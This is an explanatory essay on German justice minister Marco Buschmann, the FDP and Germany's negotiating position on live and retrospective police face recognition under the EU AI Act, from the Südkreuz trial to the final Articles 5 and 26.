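# Marco Buschmann on biometric identification and surveillance limits in the EU AI Act

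## Buschmann, facial recognition and the 2021 coalition agreement

Marco Buschmann is a German lawyer and politician of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP). He joined the party in 1994, worked for the law firm White & Case in Düsseldorf and entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2009. When the FDP lost all its seats in 2013, he lost his own, ran the party's federal office for three years, and returned in 2017 as chief whip of the parliamentary group. After the September 2021 election, he was part of the small team that led the FDP's negotiations with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens. The three parties formed the traffic-light coalition, named after their colours. Buschmann served in it as Federal Minister of Justice from 8 December 2021 until 7 November 2024, the day after it collapsed.

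Buschmann's ministry shared responsibility for Germany's position on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act's rules on remote biometric identification were among its most disputed parts. This technology recognises people at a distance, without their participation, by comparing their features, usually their faces, with a database. In 2021 the coalition had promised that European law would rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, in principle bans live identification by police, but Left party members of the Bundestag consider the exceptions so wide that they largely cancel the ban. The wording of the coalition's promise is less clear than it first appears, which makes it harder to judge how far the Act fell short.

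### How face identification works

Many people know facial recognition from their phones, where the owner agrees to its use and the phone compares one face with one pattern stored on the device. AlgorithmWatch, in *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), distinguishes this from identification, in which a system compares a face with a whole database, such as a police collection, to find out who someone is. The person being identified does not know about it.

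In live identification, a camera, for example in a station, sends video to software that finds each face and converts its measurements into a string of numbers called a template. The software then calculates how similar this template is to templates made from a watchlist of photographs, which might show people wanted by the police. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alert, and an officer looks at the two pictures and decides what to do. Berlin's data protection commissioner described the same two operations, measurement and comparison, in *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* (2017) and warned of an enormous risk of misuse.

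The operator chooses the threshold for a match. Jungle World, a Berlin weekly, pointed out in an article on the technology that a strict setting misses too many wanted people. Loosening it to catch more of them also leads the system to mistake more strangers for suspects.

Retrospective identification applies the same measurements to recorded material. Police may have a picture of an unknown robber and look for a name in a database of known faces, or they may know the suspect and search weeks of station video for every appearance. Nobody is stopped on the spot, but the police can decide whom to look for long after the recording was made, and with enough recordings they can reconstruct where a person went and whom he or she met. The civil-rights association Humanistische Union objects to both forms in an open letter because searches after the event also allow the police to build comprehensive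 profiles of people.

### The trial at Berlin Südkreuz

Germany's own debate grew out of a Federal Police test of live face recognition at Südkreuz, a large railway station in Berlin, from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018. The test used software from three manufacturers. About 300 volunteers who regularly used the station gave photographs for the watchlist and carried transponders so the police could check whether the software had missed them. The watchlist held good-quality photographs for the first six months. The police then replaced them with stills from the station's own cameras, to imitate the poorer pictures they often have of suspects.

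The three systems worked best in combination, when an alert from any one of them counted as a hit. According to figures from the final report that FDP members later cited in parliament, the combination recognised about 85 percent of the volunteers in the first half of the trial and 91 percent in the second. The false-alarm rate fell from 0.67 percent to 0.34 percent.

A third of one percent sounds negligible. The federal government's answer to questions from the Left party, the Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), contains the numbers needed to see what it amounts to. In the test weeks that the police evaluated from the second half, the systems checked about 2,010,000 people and produced 6,760 false alarms, which gives the 0.34 percent. On an average day 106,000 people pass through the station. If all of them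 walked past such cameras, the result would be

106,000 × 0.0034 ≈ 360 false alarms a day.

The test cameras filmed only about 26,000 people a day, which would mean some 88 wrong alerts a day. If ten of the 106,000 passengers are wanted, a system with a hit rate of 91 percent finds nine of them but also produces 360 wrong alerts, so roughly one alert in forty is right. This can happen even with good software, because wanted people are very rare among passengers.

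Opponents of the technology seldom mention that when the police counted an alert only if all three systems agreed, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.00018 percent, or about one false alarm every five days for the whole station. The hit rate also fell, to around two thirds, but some police forces would accept that trade-off. The low false-alarm figure is open to doubt because the watchlist was short, and a longer one would produce more chance resemblances. In the second half of the test, the systems also only had to match faces against pictures taken by the same cameras. Even so, an objection based only on errors weakens as the software improves.

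The case for police use rested on more than the hit rate. According to the Bundesregierung, an officer's attention to detail on a monitor drops after 20 minutes, so a system without this limitation would support officers without replacing them. The interior ministry stressed that the systems should raise alerts and leave every decision to the police. An officer would compare the pictures and recognise a false alarm, and the passenger would suffer no consequences. The trial did not test this step, so it does not show how often officers would judge correctly. The government's strongest example was the hunt for a suspect just before or after a terrorist attack, when several hundred false alarms might be tolerable. A motion printed by the Deutscher Bundestag records that supporters also hoped for gains in securing borders and transport hubs.

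### What the FDP objected to

FDP members, then in opposition, first questioned the legal basis for the trial. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018) contains their questions and the government's replies. The interior ministry considered a paragraph of the Federal Police Act sufficient, although parliament had written it for ordinary cameras. Drawing on lawyers' associations and legal scholars, the FDP members argued that automatically evaluating a picture is a second intrusion on top of the recording and requires its own statute. They cited the Federal Constitutional Court's 2008 ruling on scanners that check car number plates against police files. The conditions for scanning faces could hardly be laxer, they argued, because a face, unlike a number plate, is part of a person's body and stays with that person for life.

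The German government answered that it did not intend to identify everyone on film. It said the systems had compared passers-by with a test database without establishing who each of them was. It also promised to propose a specific law if it ever wanted to use the technology in regular operation.

The two sides were addressing different points here. A passenger who is not on the list stays nameless, but the software must measure every passenger's face to determine who is on it. Fortune's *Privacy, bias and safety* (2020), a report from the station, described the prospect as comparing everyone's faces with those of known suspects. The FDP called this *anlasslos*, without any specific cause, an objection that would hold even if the algorithm made no mistakes.

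A draft from the interior ministry that became public in December 2019 would have allowed the Federal Police to match camera images with biometric data to find wanted people. The ministry soon dropped the idea, at least for the time being. The FDP group still tabled a motion in January 2020, which is the fullest statement of the party's position before it entered government. In *Für ein Recht auf Anonymität im öffentlichen Raum*, Kuhle, Thomae and colleagues (2020) asked the Bundestag to commit to a right to anonymity in public. They argued that without such a right the state can attribute what someone does to a named person and link it with other data until it has an unbroken profile of that person's movements, and that a free democracy depends on citizens who can go where they like without anyone recording it.

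From this they concluded that the mass use of face recognition in public was completely disproportionate, as were applications like Clearview, an American program that identifies strangers by comparing them with public online photographs. An FDP member of parliament had called that method a dramatic attack on privacy, in remarks to the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* that the FDP passed on.

The demands were more moderate than the rhetoric. Kuhle and colleagues accepted that parliament may limit anonymity to avert dangers and prosecute crimes. They did not object to cameras at crime hotspots or to software that detects dangerous situations without identifying anyone. They wanted the right to anonymity written into German law. At the European level, they asked the government to seek only a temporary moratorium on automated mass face recognition and on applications like Clearview.

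Buschmann was one of the named signatories. He also signed *Freiheit und Sicherheit schützen* (Kuhle, Höferlin and colleagues, 2020), an October 2020 motion that called for an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, an overall account of the state's surveillance powers, in place of further restrictions. No speech or interview by him on face recognition is known from these years. As chief whip he would have signed a great many of the group's motions, so his signatures show that he supported the position but not how much it mattered to him.

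Stephan Thomae, a deputy leader of the FDP's parliamentary group, often spoke for the party on the matter. In February 2020 the head of the Federal Criminal Police Office proposed storing public video recordings centrally. Thomae replied, in the FDP's *Nein zur pauschalen Ausweitung öffentlicher Videoüberwachung* (2020), that people must not get the feeling that the state is watching them at every step. The Humanistische Union, not Thomae, spelled out the closely related argument that people who feel watched stop using their freedoms. It said that those who fear reprisals, above all members of marginalised groups, stay away from demonstrations and keep their opinions to themselves. In June 2021 the parliamentary group also cited China's social scoring system as a warning and repeated that face recognition was a new kind of surveillance, to which the rules for ordinary cameras did not apply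 (FDP-Fraktion, 2021).

Thomae offered the police more staff and better equipment instead of new surveillance measures, the FDP reported. This is a reasonable answer to general understaffing, but it does not address the government's best example, because no number of additional officers can pick one fugitive out of 106,000 passengers. A better reply would be that cameras and software bought for rare emergencies will also be there on ordinary days, and that somebody will find a use for them. Civil-liberties campaigners often make this argument, but it does not appear in the FDP's January 2020 motion.

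### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, before that year's German federal election. The proposal included a ban on live biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces. Identification counted as live if capture, comparison and result followed one another without significant delay. It also counted as live after a short delay, so that police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

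The Commission allowed exceptions for targeted searches for victims of crime, including missing children, for preventing a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life, and for finding suspects of serious offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority would have to approve each use, though in urgent cases approval could come afterwards. Member states would also have to provide for the exceptions in their own law before using them, so Germany could have had a complete ban on live police use at home by not passing such a law.

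Retrospective identification remained legal under the proposal. The Commission classed it as a high-risk application, which required testing, documentation and human oversight. The ban also did not cover private operators such as shops and stadiums. Compared with the FDP's 2020 motion, the result was mixed. The Commission proposed a permanent rule where the party had asked for a moratorium, but the rule had gaps, and the proposal did not ban matching faces with pictures from the internet.

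### Two passages in the coalition agreement

The traffic-light parties (SPD, Grüne and FDP) presented their coalition agreement, the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025*, on 24 November 2021. The agreement, which had political but no legal force, dealt with the subject in two chapters about ninety pages apart.

The earlier passage, on page 18, is in the chapter on digital technology. There the parties support the AI Act, endorse rules graded by risk and want to avoid regulation that hampers innovation. They then state in a single sentence that European law is to exclude biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring of citizens by the state ("sind europarechtlich auszuschließen").

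On page 109, under the heading "Freedom and security", the parties accept cameras at crime hotspots as a supplement to police on the street. They reject blanket video surveillance and the use of biometric capture "zu Überwachungszwecken" (for surveillance purposes). They also promise to guarantee the right to anonymity in public and on the internet. Much of this resembles the FDP's motions, as does the overall account of surveillance powers that the coalition promised on the previous page. Buschmann helped lead the negotiations, but this does not mean that he wrote either passage.

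In *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, welcomed the coalition agreement's commitments as the strongest seen in Europe so far. It took them as support for its own demand for a Europe-wide ban on facial recognition in public and on other biometric surveillance.

That reading is natural, but the parties defined none of the terms it depends on, and they mentioned neither live nor retrospective use. The police might, for example, take a recording from a public square and run it through a database in an office a week later. European law would have to exclude this search if "in public spaces" refers to where the camera recorded the face, but not if it refers to where the recognition happens. "For surveillance purposes" is also ambiguous. A prosecutor who searches old footage for one murder suspect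 would probably call it the evaluation of evidence, while the thousands of other people in the footage might consider it surveillance.

The guarantee of anonymity supports the broad reading. Kuhle and colleagues were worried about movement profiles, which require stored data, so they would not have considered someone anonymous if the police could identify them next week from today's recording. But the parties did not write "live and retrospective", even though the Commission had based its proposal on that distinction seven months earlier. In November 2022 the government took the narrow view, telling the other member states that European law must not rule out retrospective identification, as Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) reported.

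The coalition agreement also has smaller gaps. In the sentence on page 18, the word "state" qualifies only the scoring systems, so read literally, the parties also wanted to exclude biometric recognition by supermarkets, a ban the Commission had not proposed. Internet face matching, in which police compare a suspect's image with photographs publicly available online, does not obviously take place "in public spaces", although the promise of anonymity on the internet might cover it.

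The coalition also could not keep the first promise alone. Only the Council of member states and the European Parliament could write an exclusion into European law, and Germany was one of 27 governments in the Council. In a 2020 motion, the FDP had called for a German statute alongside the European measure. The three parties rejected biometric surveillance in Germany in general terms, but they announced no law against it and did not specify what Germany would do if the other governments refused.

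## Germany's position in the Council negotiations, 2022 and 2023

Under a decree the chancellor issued on 8 December 2021, Buschmann's ministry led on the AI Act jointly with the economics ministry of Robert Habeck, a Green. Other ministries had to agree before Germany could present a position in Brussels. They included the interior ministry under the Social Democrat Nancy Faeser, which is responsible for the Federal Police. The digital ministry under Volker Wissing, like Buschmann a member of the FDP, then spoke for Germany at the meetings of telecommunications ministers, who handled the Act in the Council.

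In September 2022, the German government answered questions from the conservative opposition about the AI Act (Bundesregierung, 2022). It said the previous government had submitted no comments on the Commission's proposal because of the 2021 election. The new government said it was guided by the coalition agreement and quoted the sentence that European law was to exclude biometric recognition in public spaces. It declined to say what Germany was demanding on biometrics in the Council, because the ministries were still agreeing on their comments on a new draft from the Czech Council presidency.

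On 16 March 2022 Christian Meyer-Seitz, a head of department at the justice ministry, told the Bundestag's Digital Committee that Germany would refrain from remote biometric identification, Table.Media reported in *AI Act: Germany wants an extra chapter for security agencies* (2022). Basic Tutorials' *AI Act* quotes him as saying that Germany "will not allow" such methods in the prosecution of crimes. He probably meant live identification, since the draft Act let each country decide whether to use the exceptions for it. It is unclear whether he also meant searches of recordings. His assurance covered only Germany, while the coalition had promised an exclusion for the whole of Europe.

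Meyer-Seitz wanted stronger rights to information for the people affected. He also wanted a separate chapter on security authorities, arguing that the police should have more leeway to protect the public than someone who monitors private property with AI.

No statement by Buschmann on face recognition is known from 2022 or 2023. A department head is very unlikely to have contradicted his minister in front of a parliamentary committee, but the statement came from the official rather than from Buschmann.

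### The statement of 8 November 2022

Germany sent the Council detailed comments in October 2022 and repeated the main points in November, according to Euractiv's *Tech Brief* (2023). The November statement is dated the 8th, the same day 24 organisations published an open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), urging the government to keep the promise in the coalition agreement. The public learned what Germany had written only in January 2023, when the civil-rights group Digitalcourage published the leaked statement.

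The German government wanted to exclude live biometric identification, but wrote that European law must not rule out retrospective identification, for example when investigators evaluate evidence. It wanted each country to decide whether to allow retrospective identification, and did not ask for a new police power. In the passage that Basic Thinking quotes, the government mentioned neither a minimum seriousness for the crime nor a requirement that a judge approve the search.

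Depending on its wording, a European ban on retrospective identification might have ended some of the work German police were already doing. According to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, they could already compare pictures of unknown suspects with a Federal Criminal Police Office database of 3.6 million people's faces. They were using such methods after New Year's Eve in Berlin.

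In other areas, Germany asked for more prohibitions than the other governments would accept. It wanted to ban software that replaces judges in assessing whether someone will reoffend, and to stop authorities using AI lie detectors or emotion recognition. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use*, which draws on Euractiv's analysis, also reports a proposed ban on AI that monitors employees' performance. On these points Germany was closer to the European Parliament than to most of the Council.

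The government also lobbied to take the use of AI by authorities out of the Act and regulate it in a separate law, which went further than the extra chapter Meyer-Seitz had asked for. This seems hard to reconcile with a ban on live police identification in the same Act, unless the prohibitions were to stay and only the rules for permitted systems were to move. AlgorithmWatch objected that people can hardly defend themselves against the police or the asylum authorities, so the requirements should be especially strict there.

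### The general approach of December 2022

The member states' ambassadors, including Germany's, agreed on a text on 18 November, ten days after the German statement. Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reported that Germany still hoped for later adjustments. The ministers adopted the text on 6 December as the Council's general approach.

The ministers in the Council kept the Commission's ban on live biometric identification by police, together with its exceptions. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, they then added an exception allowing police, border, immigration and asylum authorities to use the technology on anyone who refused to give a name during an identity check or could not prove their identity. The ministers also decided that prisons and border control areas were not public spaces, so the ban did not apply there. Online spaces also fell outside the definition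 because they are not physical places.

The exception for identity checks applied to someone an officer had already stopped, unlike a search through a crowd, but it did not require suspicion of a serious crime. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, was more worried about the older exceptions. He argued that the police are looking for thousands of suspects and victims at any time, so they could always justify running the cameras. The requirement that a court approve each use partly answers this objection, but it would not help much if the police always had another name to submit.

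Germany voted for the text in a unanimous vote, according to the draft minutes, the Council of the EU's *Entwurf eines Protokolls* (2023). It added a short declaration, available in English in the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022). In it, the government supported the presidency's text but saw some need for improvement "on certain aspects" and referred to its comments of 8 November. It trusted that the negotiators would consider these points in the trilogue, the closed talks with Parliament and the Commission. Wissing also said at the meeting that there was "still room for improvement".

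Germany's declaration does not mention biometrics. Austria also voted in favour, but said in the minutes that a partial ban covering only law enforcement was not enough. It wanted a ban in principle for all purposes, with exceptions only where they were proportionate and in the public interest. Germany's objections to the biometric rules appeared only in a document that the government had not published.

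A German vote against the text would probably not have stopped it, because the Council can adopt such laws by qualified majority. Waiting for the trilogue also made some sense, since Parliament might win what the other governments had refused. But Germany no longer negotiated for itself at that stage, and Basic Thinking pointed out that it would have less influence there than in the Council.

### The charge of a broken promise

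After the leak, Digitalcourage accused the government of breaking the coalition agreement and quoted the sentence on excluding biometric recognition in public spaces. Basic Thinking came to the same conclusion from the later passage against biometric capture for surveillance, which it read as a ban without exceptions. It also feared that stored recordings would make mass surveillance possible even without live identification, and found it unclear where "real time" ended.

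Members of the Left party put the charge to the government in the summer of 2023, and the Bundesregierung (2023) replied in August that it had not departed from the coalition agreement. It argued that the coalition had rejected biometric capture "for surveillance purposes" and that Germany had asked only that European law not exclude retrospective identification, for instance in evaluating evidence. It added that any use by the German state would still need a constitutional legal basis, like every other investigative measure. The government considered the boundary between live and retrospective use clear enough because courts could interpret the terms and the draft addressed the risk of circumvention.

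This is a fair defence against Basic Thinking's version of the charge, because the words "for surveillance purposes" can be read that way. It does not answer Digitalcourage's version, because a year earlier the government had quoted the other sentence, on recognition in public spaces, as the guide to its negotiating position, and that sentence contains no exception for evidence. The government could have relied on the ambiguity of "in public spaces", but it did not.

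The Left had also asked whether retrospective identification requires the state to collect and store biometric data first. Investigators can do little with a suspect's face unless they have recordings or a database to compare it with. The government did not answer directly, and it gave no view on the clause that let each member state permit live identification, although it had wanted to exclude live use nine months earlier. It referred instead to its introductory remarks, which said its position was based on the general approach and the improvements it had requested. Germany had not formally given up its objection to live use, but the government was no longer stating that objection plainly to parliament.

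### Parliament's wider ban and the Council's demands

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a much wider ban. It wanted to prohibit live identification in publicly accessible spaces, and to prohibit retrospective identification except when police were prosecuting serious crimes and a judge had authorised the search (Pingen 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*).

Parliament's position on live use was close to what Germany had requested. Their positions on retrospective use were closer than the word "ban" suggests, because Parliament's exception would have covered the government's own example of evidence if the crime was serious and a judge agreed. The exception would not have covered minor crimes such as shoplifting.

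How isolated Germany was in the Council also depended on the type of identification. Before Parliament settled its position, Svenja Hahn, an FDP member who negotiated for the liberal group there, said that only Germany opposed biometric mass surveillance in the Council, and that it did so because of the coalition agreement. Her remark appears in Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, a press release about an event at which campaigners called for pressure on the governments. Her claim that Germany was alone was an exaggeration, at least by December 2022, because Austria also objected. Still, heise online reported that calls for a general ban, including the German government's, had failed to impress most member states.

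Germany agreed with most member states on retrospective identification, as shown by the list of demands that the Council presented in the final trilogue in December 2023. Henning published the list in full in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*. The governments rejected both a ban on retrospective use and the court approval requirement that Parliament wanted. They were willing to classify it as high-risk, require users to notify the supervisory authorities, and let individual countries pass stricter laws. This matched Germany's request of November 2022 almost exactly.

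The governments still insisted on exceptions for live identification. Police could use it to look for people suspected of listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list ranged from terrorism, murder and rape to computer crime, environmental crime and trafficking in cultural goods. A judge would have to authorise each use in advance, except in urgent cases, when police could start at once and apply within 48 hours. If the judge refused, they would have to stop and delete the results.

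The draft also required two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acted on it, but waived this requirement for police and border authorities where it was disproportionate under national or European law. The Left had asked about an earlier version of this waiver, and the German government had replied only that it had approved the general approach. The waiver weakens the reassurance from the Südkreuz debate that officers would catch the software's mistakes, since one hurried officer might be the only check.

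The Council's list was a joint document, so it does not show how hard Germany argued against the exceptions for live use. That autumn Germany also joined France and Italy in pushing for lighter rules on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind programs such as ChatGPT. Germany is not known to have formed a similar alliance on face recognition.

### A principled line or a compromise

One can read the German position as a matter of principle. An investigator evaluating evidence starts from a crime and looks for the perpetrator. The FDP's old objection to scanning people without specific cause applies far more clearly to live identification than to such a search, and a liberal justice minister could have defended this distinction without embarrassment.

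However, the German statement separated live from retrospective use, which is a difference in timing. A live search for one escaped murderer also starts from a crime, while software that goes through a week of station video measures thousands of bystanders. To protect targeted investigations, Germany could have asked for the conditions that make a search targeted, such as a serious offence and a judge's approval. Parliament did so in June 2023, but the German government did not take this up in its August reply. The government could say that German law would supply such conditions, but then German law could have regulated live identification as well, and the coalition had specifically promised to act through European law.

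The other reading is that the justice and economics ministries got their exclusion of live use and the interior ministry got its exception for recordings. AlgorithmWatch, citing its sources in *How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks of AI* (2022), reported that the demands to weaken the biometric limits came from the interior ministry. The sources are anonymous and AlgorithmWatch was campaigning for a ban, so this is not proof, but it fits the ministry's record. The interior ministry had run the Südkreuz trial and drafted the 2019 plan for face matching under a conservative minister, and it is responsible for the Federal Police whichever party is in charge.

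The parliamentary group of Faeser's own party, the SPD, named biometric recognition in public spaces as a red line in its *KI-Verordnung*, without limiting this to live use. The stricter position therefore had support among the Social Democrats as well as in the FDP, which makes party loyalty a weaker explanation for the disagreement.

A compromise seems the more likely explanation, mainly because it accounts for the missing conditions. The ministries may still all have accepted the live ban on principle and disagreed only about recordings. AlgorithmWatch thought that Buschmann and Habeck should remind Faeser of the coalition's promise, which suggests that campaigners hoped Buschmann would be an ally. It is not known whether he argued for a ban on retrospective identification or was content to let it go.

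## The final text and Buschmann's verdict, 2023 and 2024

### The deal of December 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after 38 hours of talks over three days. Spain, which held the Council presidency, negotiated for the governments. An official who took part recalled that everyone was exhausted and that the talks turned to the prohibitions only at six in the morning (quoted in Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*).

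Five days later Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a head of department at Buschmann's ministry, reported on the result to the Bundestag's Digital Committee. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), he said that Germany had always pressed for a ban on live identification and wanted retrospective identification to remain legal. He said most governments in the Council had not supported a strict live ban, and France had been very worried about doing without the technology at the Olympic Games. He still thought a ban in principle, with few exceptions for serious crimes, came very close to the German position. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economics ministry, agreed. Neither had a complete text yet.

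Meyer-Cabri also told the committee that Germany had backed its demand for a ban on live biometric identification with a declaration in the minutes. If he meant the December 2022 declaration, he overstated what it said, because that text did not mention biometrics.

Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP asked about loopholes, pointing out that Europeans travel freely and so could be affected by countries that care less about civil rights. Meyer-Cabri answered that a judge would have to approve retrospective identification as well, and called this a very important barrier. Germany is not known to have asked for it, and the governments' joint list of demands had rejected it.

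The first reactions in the coalition parties were mixed but friendly. The FDP's Svenja Hahn said that the negotiators had prevented biometric mass surveillance, although a complete ban on live identification had failed because of the member states (Reuters, 2023). In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023), two Social Democratic members of the Bundestag also regretted the missing ban and credited Parliament with preventing mass surveillance. They named the search for victims and the defence against terrorism as the permitted purposes, but left out the search for suspects, which police would probably use more often than either.

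### Live identification under Article 5

Article 5 of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), prohibits live identification by police in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people, or specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
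- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on a list in the annex, if the country concerned punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The Commission had proposed three years. Maggiore and colleagues count 16 offences on the list and report that France, Italy and several other governments wanted a longer one. Article 5 no longer contains the exception the ministers had added in December 2022 for people who refuse to identify themselves. But according to recital 33, in the Act's explanatory preamble, police may still use information systems to identify such people during an identity check, without prior authorisation under the Act.

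Before using a system, a police force must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must then authorise each use. The police must show, with objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate. The authorisation may cover only the period, place and people that are strictly necessary. In an urgent case, the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, half the time the governments had demanded. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

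Police may also register late in urgent cases, but the text contains no such exception for the impact assessment. A police force that has not prepared for live identification therefore cannot lawfully start using it on the day of an attack.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output, and they must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority of each use.

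Even if the police meet all these conditions, they need a national law, as under the Commission's proposal. Each country decides whether to allow live identification, and for which of the purposes and offences. It may also pass stricter rules, as AlgorithmWatch (2024) urged the Bundestag to do in March 2024.

The ban still does not cover private operators, who remain subject to general data protection law. But Article 5 prohibits everyone from using AI to build face databases by scraping pictures untargeted from the internet or surveillance cameras. This partly meets the FDP's 2020 demand on Clearview. It is less clear whether it also stops the police from comparing a single suspect's picture with photographs online. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

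### Retrospective identification under Article 26

The Act treats retrospective identification as a high-risk application, and Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets the main conditions for police. Police who search for a person suspected or convicted of an offence must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. Unlike Article 5, Article 26(10) does not describe this authority as "independent".

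There is no list of offences and no minimum sentence. Each search must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific crime. The police may never use the technology in an untargeted way, without a link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a particular missing person. As with live identification, they must stop and delete the data if permission is refused, and a match alone cannot justify a decision against anyone. They must record each use in the police file and report on their use once a year.

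One exception greatly weakens the authorisation rule. The police need no approval when they first try to identify a possible suspect, as long as they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. They can therefore put a name to an unknown face, one of the most obvious uses of the technology, without going to a judge.

The Act also does not require a special national law for retrospective identification, though countries may again set stricter rules. These conditions take effect later than the ban on live use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

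The adopted text is less strict than the deal Parliament had described. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the December agreement, police could use retrospective identification only to search for people suspected or convicted of a serious crime, and biometric identification would require a judge's prior approval. Under the adopted text, the crime need not be serious, approval can come two days late, and no approval is needed for a first identification.

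The Council completed a full draft on 22 December, and in January Hahn called the text an attack on civil rights, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. She warned of uses otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China. Table.Media reported that she blamed the Spanish presidency for a text that no longer matched the agreement, and that the FDP especially opposed the wording on biometric recognition. Campaigners made the same complaint in La Quadrature du Net's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, saying that the Spanish negotiators had promised no substantive changes after 8 December.

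Hahn was right about the main point, because the word "serious" appears in the press release but not in the law. Some of her other objections went too far. According to Galaxus, an online retailer's magazine that summarised her remarks to netzpolitik.org, she said police could use face recognition even for minor administrative offences. Article 26 requires a link to a criminal offence, and in Germany an administrative offence such as a parking violation is not a crime. But the Act lets each country decide what is a crime. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi gave the example of abortion in Poland. This objection is harder to answer, because a stricter German law would not help anyone there.

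### A suspect at a railway station

Suppose the police suspect a man of armed robbery. They have his name and a good photograph, and an informant says he will take a train from Berlin Südkreuz on Friday.

To search for the man live, the police first need a German law that allows live identification for this purpose and this offence. Without one, the search is illegal. They also need a registered system and a completed impact assessment, and then a judge's approval. Armed robbery is on the list of offences and carries far more than four years in prison. The informant's tip gives reason to expect the man at Südkreuz on Friday, so the judge could allow a search there that day, for his face only. If the tip arrives an hour before the train leaves, the police can switch the system on and apply for approval by the next day. When the software raises an alert, an officer must check it before anyone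 makes an arrest.

The restriction to one face also makes the search more accurate. In the Südkreuz trial, with a watchlist of about 300 people, the false-alarm rate of 0.34 percent would have meant some 360 false alarms a day. If false alarms fall in proportion to the length of the list, which is only roughly true, a list of one gives

360 ÷ 300 ≈ 1 false alarm a day.

The software would still measure the faces of all 106,000 people who pass through the station on an average day.

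Now suppose that nobody saw the man on Friday, and on Monday the police want to know whether he came through in the previous week. They use the software to search the station's recordings, which cover about 740,000 passages through the station, for this one man. Because this is a search for a known suspect, they need authorisation, but they can ask for it up to 48 hours later, when they may already have the result. The Act does not require a specific German law for this search, although the German government had said in August 2023 that any such use would need a constitutional legal basis.

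The conditions are looser still if the police have only a camera picture of the robber and do not know who he is. They can compare the picture with a police database to identify him, and the Act does not require anyone to authorise this.

The difference is greatest for petty crime. If the man had stolen a bottle of perfume, the police could not use live identification. Theft carries up to five years in prison in Germany, but it is not on the list. The police could still use retrospective identification if they could argue that it was strictly necessary for the case.

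The police might also try to avoid the rules on live use by waiting. Hahn feared that an evaluation could count as retrospective after only a few minutes. Recital 17 of the Act makes this unlikely, because it rules out using minor delays to avoid those rules and describes systems as retrospective only where the comparison follows after a "significant delay". But the recital does not define how long that delay must be, which leaves a gap until a court or a national law settles it. If the police searched the recordings from ten o'clock at noon, they might still catch the man on his train and get most of the benefit of a live search.

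### Buschmann's statement of 2 February 2024

For some weeks it was uncertain whether the governments would accept the text. Biometric Update noted media reports that Germany, France, Austria and Italy were among the countries with reservations. On 2 February 2024 the member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously. In *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion) said it was relieved that the government was now united in supporting the Act, and that it wanted to use the leeway the Act left for better protection against remote biometric identification.

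Buschmann's verdict appeared the same day in an English press release from the economics ministry, BMWK (2024). He called it "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe". He said the Act promoted innovation while dealing appropriately with the risks, and struck the right balance between the two. He also praised Europe as a pioneer. His one qualification was that governments would have to keep monitoring and evaluating the development of AI to preserve this balance.

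Buschmann did not mention biometrics in the quoted statement. Further down in the release, in a list of results that quotes neither minister, the government says that the Act sets strict and limiting requirements for remote biometric identification and prevents "nationwide" biometric surveillance. Silicon Saxony's *BMWK* (2024), a reprint in a different translation, has "widespread" instead. Buschmann's justice ministry also presented the result in a press release that day, which PwC Deutschland's *Rahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz in der EU einstimmig gebilligt* (2024) summarises. But the sentence on surveillance is the government's, and it would be wrong to quote it as Buschmann's.

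No more specific statement by Buschmann on the biometric rules is known from between December 2023 and May 2024, though he may have made one in a little-known speech or interview.

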